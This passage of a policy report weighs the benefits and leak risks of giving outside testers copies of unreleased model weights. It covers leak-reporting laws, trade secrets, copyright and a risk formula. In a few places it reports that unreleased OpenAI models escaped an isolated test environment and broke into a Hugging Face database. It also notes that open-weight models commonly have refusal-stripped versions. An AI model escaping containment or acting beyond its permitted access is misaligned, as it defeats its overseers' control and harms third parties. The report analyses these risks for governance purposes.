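|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Access to or transfer of weights from secure storage by an unauthorised actor | 5 days | Too small |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Unauthorised access or copying that results in death or injury | 15 days | Too small, and no known injury |
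| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours | Too small, and no known injury |

For a larger model, the EU code would usually require a report, but its wording fits theft better than a leak by a recipient. If an approved researcher posted the files, the developer would have only a weak argument that nothing reportable had happened. The researcher was authorised to have the files, and the strangers who download them don't take them from the developer's secure storage. But the code calls for signatories to interpret it according to its purpose, and elsewhere it includes accidental leakage among the threats they must guard against.

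Companies that haven't signed the EU's code of practice have a better argument that they need not report a leak, because the AI Act itself defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A leak that has not yet led to such harm may not qualify. Llama 3.1 405B took well over 10²⁵ operations to train, so it would have been large enough for the EU rules, but Meta isn't a signatory. Even a signatory would have had five days to report the leak, and Meta had released the model by then.

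The American state laws leave a much larger gap. In California, a leak that hurts nobody does not by itself trigger the reporting duty, however capable the model. An earlier version of New York's bill covered theft and accidental release of weights if there was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been harmed yet. That would have been more useful, because officials can do more about an attack before it happens.

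Reports to the AI Office also don't have to be public, so researchers comparing the records of testers and customers might still lack the figures.

### Confidentiality agreements and licences

A confidentiality agreement binds the tester or customer who signs it. It can limit which employees may use the files and on which machines, and require the recipient to report a loss and delete everything at the end. If the recipient breaks the agreement, the developer can sue for compensation or ask a court to order the recipient to stop. Depending on the terms, a company that signed may have to pay even if an employee leaked the files against its instructions.

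Compensation for a leak is a poor substitute for control of the weights. The developer has to show how much money it lost, which is difficult if it planned to give the model away. If the model was closed and valuable, a small non-profit tester may be unable to pay for the loss, even if it clearly breached the contract.

A licence such as LLaMA's binds only people who accept it, so it doesn't bind strangers who download leaked weights without signing anything. To take legal action against them, the developer needs some right in the weights themselves, such as copyright. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) notes that restrictions in AI licences can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence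 forbade it.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law can apply to people who never signed a contract. In both the EU and the United States, it protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unreleased weights fit this description well. The developer can sue the leaker and anyone who obtained the files knowing, or having good reason to know, that they had been disclosed improperly.

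The owner must have treated the information as secret. Sharing weights under a confidentiality agreement is compatible with that. Mistral might have had more difficulty showing this for miqu, which it said it had shared fairly freely.

The protection also weakens as the files spread. In 1999, a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs appeared online, and the industry body that controlled the encryption sued people who had reposted it. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court lifted a preliminary order against one of them because the information had spread so widely that it was probably no longer a secret. Weights that thousands of people have downloaded could lose protection in the same way. A developer that finds a leak within hours may still get an order against the few people who have the files, if it can identify them. Once the files have been on BitTorrent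 for a week, the developer's only claim of much value is likely to be the one against the original leaker.

### Copyright and takedown notices

It is disputed whether copyright covers model weights. If it does, every unauthorised copy is an infringement, including copies made by strangers long after the weights become public. This would give a developer a much stronger position.

The main argument against American copyright protection for model weights is that no person chooses them and they serve a function. Copyright protects works by human authors, but a program adjusts the billions of weights automatically during training. Copyright also protects expression, not methods of operation. When wolfram combined miqu's weights in spite of the "NOMERGE" licence, wolfram relied on a version of this argument.

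A developer can still argue that copyright protects the weights because they express people's choices of training data, model design and settings. It can also compare weights to a compiled program, which copyright protects even though a machine produces it from code that a person wrote. The comparison is imperfect because a compiled program carries out that person's instructions, while nobody wrote what the weights contain. EU law poses a similar difficulty because it requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation.

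Copyright normally covers the code that runs a model, because programmers wrote it, but a person with leaked weights can often run them with other software.

A developer can use copyright law to get leaked weights taken down without first proving in court that copyright covers them. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, it can send a hosting site a notice claiming infringement, and the site has a strong incentive to remove the files because doing so protects it from liability. Meta used such notices after the LLaMA leak. If the uploader objects, the site can restore the files after 10 to 14 working days unless the developer sues. A developer that doubts its copyright may prefer not to sue, since losing would establish that others can copy its weights too.

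In the EU, people can also notify hosts of other kinds of illegal content, so a developer could base its complaint on trade secrets. As with LLaMA, either kind of notice can make a leaked model harder to find but can't stop people from sharing copies they already have.

### US federal policy since 2024

In July 2024, NTIA considered whether the US government should restrict open weights, asking how much risk they add to that of closed models and other existing technology. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, monitor the gap between closed and open models, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

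The report acknowledged that waiting has a weakness, because evidence that a model is too dangerous to publish might appear only after someone has developed or released it. Outside tests before release could provide that evidence in time. NTIA supported outside research and, if appropriate, mandatory audits.

NTIA wrote the report under an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Six months later, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal framework for developing or releasing open-weight models. As of late 2026, still no general federal law requires developers to have outsiders test a model before publishing its weights.

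According to Soares, members of Congress have proposed that developers be able to suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. Developers could do this to a model on their own servers, but not to a leaked copy on someone else's.

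## When deeper testing is worth the risk of a leak

Existing law mostly leaves developers to decide whether to give outsiders a copy of unreleased weights. The decision should depend on how likely the copy is to leak, and on whether outside testers would find dangers that the developer's own staff would miss. Nobody has good figures for either, but a rough calculation can show which unknowns matter most. The calculation below is an illustration made for this report. No developer is known to use it, and most of its inputs are guesses.

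### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose n outside organisations each hold a copy, and each has the same chance p of leaking it before release, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep it safe is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Leak chance per holder | 1 holder | 10 holders | 50 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
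| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |

CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, makes the same point about keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. It says the risk of a leak grows exponentially with the number of holders, which is an overstatement. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking, the first ten add 9.6 percentage points to the total risk and the next ten add 8.6. But CERT/CC is right that a very low risk per holder can add up to a serious one, and it acknowledges that the chance of a leak is hard to measure.

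### If the developer plans to publish the weights

A leak before a planned open release gives the public early what it would probably have got anyway. On this simple view, giving out copies pays if:

(1 − P) × q × a × H > P × (c × H + E)

The left side is the expected gain. If nothing leaks, outside testers have probability q of finding a serious fault the developer would have missed. The developer then has probability a of acting on it, by fixing the model or cancelling the release, which avoids harm H.

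The right side is the expected loss. After a leak, the developer can no longer stop the model from spreading. The developer's own later tests would have stopped the release with probability c, so the leak causes an average loss of c × H. E is the harm from people getting the model early.

In this example, ten holders each have a 1% chance of a leak, and *H* is 100 units of harm. Outside testers have a 10% chance of finding a missed fault. OpenAI acted on half of the recommendations from the outside reviewers of gpt-oss, so *a* could be 50%, although those reviewers were commenting on OpenAI's methods, not reporting dangerous faults. The developer's remaining tests have a 5% chance of stopping the release, and early arrival counts as 1 unit of harm.

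The expected gain from sharing is 0.904 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 100, or 4.5 units. The expected loss is 0.096 × (0.05 × 100 + 1), or 0.58 units. The gain is much larger than the loss, and would still be slightly larger if the testers' chance of finding a missed fault were only 1.3%.

| Change to the example | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does sharing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 0.57 | Yes |
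| 50 holders instead of 10 | 3.0 | 2.4 | Yes, narrowly |
| Leak chance of 5% each | 3.0 | 2.4 | Yes, narrowly |
| Testers' chance of finding a missed fault is 1% | 0.45 | 0.57 | No |
| Developer's own tests have a 50% chance of stopping the release | 4.5 | 4.9 | No, narrowly |
| Early arrival does 50 units of harm | 4.5 | 5.3 | No |
| A bad release does 10 units of harm, not 100 | 0.45 | 0.14 | Yes |

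H appears on both sides, so it nearly cancels out if early arrival does little harm. In that case, two people whose estimates of a model's danger differ tenfold can still agree on whether to share it. The decision depends mainly on whether outsiders are likely to stop a bad release that the developer's own remaining tests wouldn't.

The row with a 50% chance describes a developer that is still testing the model and seriously doubts whether to release it. A leak at that point would be a large loss, so the developer should probably finish its quickest tests before it shares copies. It also shouldn't wait until the last few days. A leak would then be almost no loss, but the testers would have little time to find a fault, and the developer would be reluctant to act on one.

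### How many holders, and for how long

The row with 50 holders makes sharing look better than it is because it compares 50 holders with none, when the usual alternative is ten. Going from ten to 50 cuts the net benefit from 3.9 units to 0.7 if the additional holders find nothing new. To make up for the extra leak risk, they would have to raise the chance of finding a missed fault from 10% to 21%. That would be difficult because they mostly run the same tests as the first ten.

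Launch partners add to the leak risk without looking for dangers, so a developer shouldn't count them as safety testers.

A developer can reduce the risk that launch partners add by sending them the files later. CERT/CC notes that not everyone needs to know about a software flaw at the same time. The people who must write the fix usually hear early, while the companies that will install it can wait. Suppose each holder of a model has a 0.25% chance of leaking it per week. If ten testers and 40 launch partners all have the files for four weeks, the chance of a leak is 39%. If the launch partners get them only for the last week, it falls to 18%, and many of the remaining leaks would happen too late to do much damage.

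### If the developer never meant to publish

The calculation is much less favourable to sharing copies of a closed model. Outside testers can't stop an open release that nobody has planned. They can only help the developer improve its hosted service, and the developer can often repair that after launch anyway. A leak, on the other hand, puts the weights in public hands for good. Call the harm that testing prevents in the service S, and the harm from leaked weights L. Sharing copies then pays if:

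q × a × S > P × L

The factor 1 − P drops out because the developer can still fix its service after a leak. With the same testers as before, S at 20 units and L at 100, the expected gain is 1 unit and the expected loss is 9.6. Even if faults in the service could do as much harm as a leak, the expected gain would be only 5 units. With S at 20, the developer would break even at a total leak chance of 1%, equivalent to one holder at 1% or about ten at 0.1% each.

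L could be higher than the harm from an ordinary open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that someone who has stolen a closed model faces none of the legal or commercial pressures that encourage its developer to deploy it safely. The developer would also lose money, since closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the report.

But L shrinks as open models catch up, and it could also shrink if running a model came to require much more computing power. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while developers use 100 times as much computing power to run their models. Someone with stolen weights would save the cost of training, which falls about fourfold each year according to the essay, but would still have to pay to run the model. Leaked weights would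 then be worth much less to a company that wanted to serve millions of people, though they could still be useful to an attacker who needed only a few good answers.

### Why past leaks don't give a leak rate

The calculation depends heavily on p, but the public record can't supply it, because developers don't publish how many copies they have shared.

There is too little data to estimate how often outside testers leak weights. Four academic groups held GPT-2 without a known leak. Even if each had had a 53% chance of leaking it, there would have been a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no leaks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to see no leaks among 299 similar groups.

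The LLaMA leak doesn't establish a leak rate either, without a count of how many applicants Meta had sent the weights to by then. One leak among 100 applicants would suggest a rate of 1%, while one among 1,000 would suggest 0.1%. Researchers who got the weights later don't belong in the count, because the files were already on BitTorrent and nobody needed to leak them.

People study LLaMA and miqu because they leaked, so a leak rate calculated from such cases would be too high. But leaks that stay private are never recorded, so any count of leaks is too low. There is no way to tell which bias is larger.

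The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That finding is consistent with the LLaMA and miqu leaks, since the people who leaked those models had apparently received them with permission. It also provides little evidence of how often authorised recipients leak weights.

Charnock and colleagues call leaks by outside evaluators unlikely but don't give a figure. They suggest that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the risks, because companies often arrange outside assessments when no law requires them. These voluntary assessments are reasonable evidence about hosted tests, which companies have mostly chosen, but much weaker evidence about handing over copies of the weights, which they have mostly avoided. A company also weighs the risks to itself, which may not include harm to the public.

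### Where the simple calculation goes wrong

The formula treats all holders as equally careful. If nine holders each have a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights and a tenth has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 10.8%. Without the tenth holder, it is 0.9%. A developer may therefore reduce the risk more by refusing one careless applicant than by halving the list.

Holders' risks may not be independent either. If 50 organisations keep their copies with the same cloud company, and a break-in there is the only danger, a 1% chance of a break-in means a 1% chance of a leak, not the 39.5% that 50 independent 1% risks would give. But the risk per holder may rise with the number of holders, because people may take less care when hundreds of others have the same files and nobody expects to be caught.

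Model weights can leak even if no outsiders hold them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that leading developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service. If the risk from a developer's own staff is 5%, ten outside holders at 1% each raise the total to 14.1%. That is an increase of 9.1 percentage points, compared with 9.6 if the staff posed no risk, so the risk from staff only slightly reduces the developer's reason to worry about testers.

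Test results can also be harder to act on than the formula implies. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. After extensive tests, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that the model might help a moderately well-funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. An outside tester may likewise report a worrying but inconclusive result, and a developer with a launch date will be tempted to read it favourably.

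Zhang wants developers to state in advance what sort of attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's skill, money and time. This would make estimates of H easier to compare. A fault that helps an experienced laboratory may be useless to a lone beginner, so two testers may disagree about the danger because they are picturing different attackers.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with more access and time are less likely to overestimate a model's dangerous abilities. Even when a model has no faults to find, good outside testing could therefore keep its developer from cancelling a useful release.

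### Leaked versions with reduced safeguards

Testers often want a version of a model that refuses less. If the developer already plans to release the model openly, leaking this version instead of the ordinary one mostly means that people get a less restricted model sooner, because others will make similar versions soon after the release. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quoted Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, as saying that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, meaning one with its refusals removed. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that word. Some may be copies or variants of others, but removing refusals is clearly routine.

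Defences against harmful fine-tuning don't yet reduce the risk much. Casper and colleagues expect that practical defences can only make such fine-tuning more laborious. Even when a model resists it for thousands of training steps, they say, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be harder, but they think it's unclear how hard.

In the example of a planned release, suppose a leak of the reduced-safeguard version would make early arrival five times as harmful. The expected loss would rise from 0.57 to 0.96 units, still far below the expected gain of 4.5.

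The leak would be more serious if the developer had done more than remove refusals. For example, the further training that OpenAI gave its altered versions of gpt-oss costs far more to repeat than removing refusals does.

Leaking a model trained on unfiltered data would be worse still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which removing harmful training data prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Removing a model's refusals doesn't give it knowledge it never learned. But a developer that wants to check its filtering may give testers a second model trained on unfiltered data, and a leak of that model would release knowledge the published one never had.

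Anyone who obtained a closed model's ordinary weights could strip out the refusals. Sending testers the ordinary version and letting them alter it themselves would therefore reduce the harm from a leak only slightly.

### The case for sharing copies widely

Developers have blind spots, and a more varied group of testers is more likely to check what they overlook. Charnock and colleagues make this argument for outside evaluation in general. They add that lasting access to a fixed version of a model makes it harder for the developer to report only its best runs. Testers who hold a copy of the weights are sure of that access.

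People who favour wide sharing therefore think that q is high and rises with the number of testers, and that p is low. They are most likely to be right about a model that is no more capable than existing open ones and is due for release within weeks. Even then, ten testers with different specialities would be more useful than 50 with the same one.

Holding a copy also makes the tester responsible for containing the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models without their usual guardrails had escaped from an isolated environment during a hacking test and broken into a Hugging Face database. If OpenAI couldn't contain its own models, a small non-profit might not be able to either. The formula leaves out the damage a model can do during a test even if nobody copies its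 weights.

### The case for hosted access only

In the example of a planned release, giving ten testers copies has a net benefit of 3.9 units. Hosted access with no leak risk would match that if it gave the testers a 7.9% chance of finding a missed fault, compared with 10% for copies. So hosted access is the better choice if it preserves more than about four-fifths of the testers' chance of finding the fault.

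That seems achievable for most tests, since researchers could have run nearly all of the published white-box experiments on hosted weights. The main dispute is therefore how much a copy adds to q. Supporters of sharing copies can argue that a tester on the developer's machines may hold back its best questions or lose days to a faulty interface. For a closed model, a copy would need to offer a much larger advantage, because a leak would do much more harm.

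Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, from a monitored API to hosted fine-tuning and perhaps eventually to open weights, as long as the evidence supports each step. It says the stages must move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date. The company hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify the next stage or what should stop it, so a developer could follow the proposal and still move too fast.

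Hosted fine-tuning can also show how people would misuse open weights. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open release will usually not want to block harmful training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse while it can still change its plans.

One compromise is to run some of a model's layers on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server, so that a leak from the user would be incomplete. But attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back. The two machines also have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down. This isn't yet a good substitute for either giving the user a full copy or hosting the whole model.

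### The case for testing in-house

A developer's own staff already have what they need to make a serious attempt at turning the model dangerous, as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss. They don't need a contract or a new interface, and they can keep testing until the last day before release. Outsiders can still review the method without having the weights, so the developer can get some of the benefit of their advice without risking a leak.

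Supporters of in-house testing think a competent internal team would find nearly everything an outsider would. But an internal team may share the assumptions of the people who built the model, and its managers want to release the model.

In-house testing has dangers of its own, as OpenAI's escaped models showed. Transformer warns that an employee could give a model's weights to a foreign government. The programmer antirez expects the first serious AI incident to happen inside a leading company, or through a mistake by its employees or the few outsiders with access. These risks are good reasons for developers to improve their own security, but not for giving outside testers copies of the weights, because developers will run internal tests and face these risks either way.

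### The case for publishing early

The fourth option is to publish the weights soon and let everyone test them. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and many other companies also signed, makes the best-known argument for this. It says open weights let a broad community find weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Intruders can also breach closed models, and if everyone depends on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. The letter concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace.

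Some practical evidence supports the claim that defenders need open models. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified the company's work as an attack. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model nearly as capable as the leading ones.

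In the formula, publishing early makes the chance of a leak irrelevant, because the developer has released the weights itself. The developer also gives up any chance to stop the release, which is a certain loss of 6 units in the example. Public testing would have to produce about 10 units of benefit, through better defences and safer later models, to do as well as giving ten testers copies first. Supporters may think this is easy to achieve, since thousands of people would examine the model instead of ten organisations. They can also argue that H is small, because another developer will soon publish something similar.

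Özcan and colleagues give an example that partly supports this last point. In 2025, Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as carrying a potentially high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction, while the open-weight DeepSeek R1 beat it on general benchmarks, which don't measure that risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. If every developer treats its own release as harmless because the next company will do the same, no developer has a reason to stop.

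Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter within days in a post published by Anthropic. He said that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he agreed that they widen access and increase competition. But he disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He worried especially about biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

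Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the letter's signatories sell the chips and cloud services needed to run open ones. Still, Amodei's distinction between fields is useful. A software company can sometimes fix a newly discovered flaw within days, so public testing may help defenders keep up with attackers. But if the first public test of a model reveals that it can help someone start a pandemic, a better safeguard in the next version would come too late.

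Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The letter also favours rigorous testing, but presents it as something that open weights make possible. The order matters to testers because only those who test before publication can still persuade the developer not to publish.
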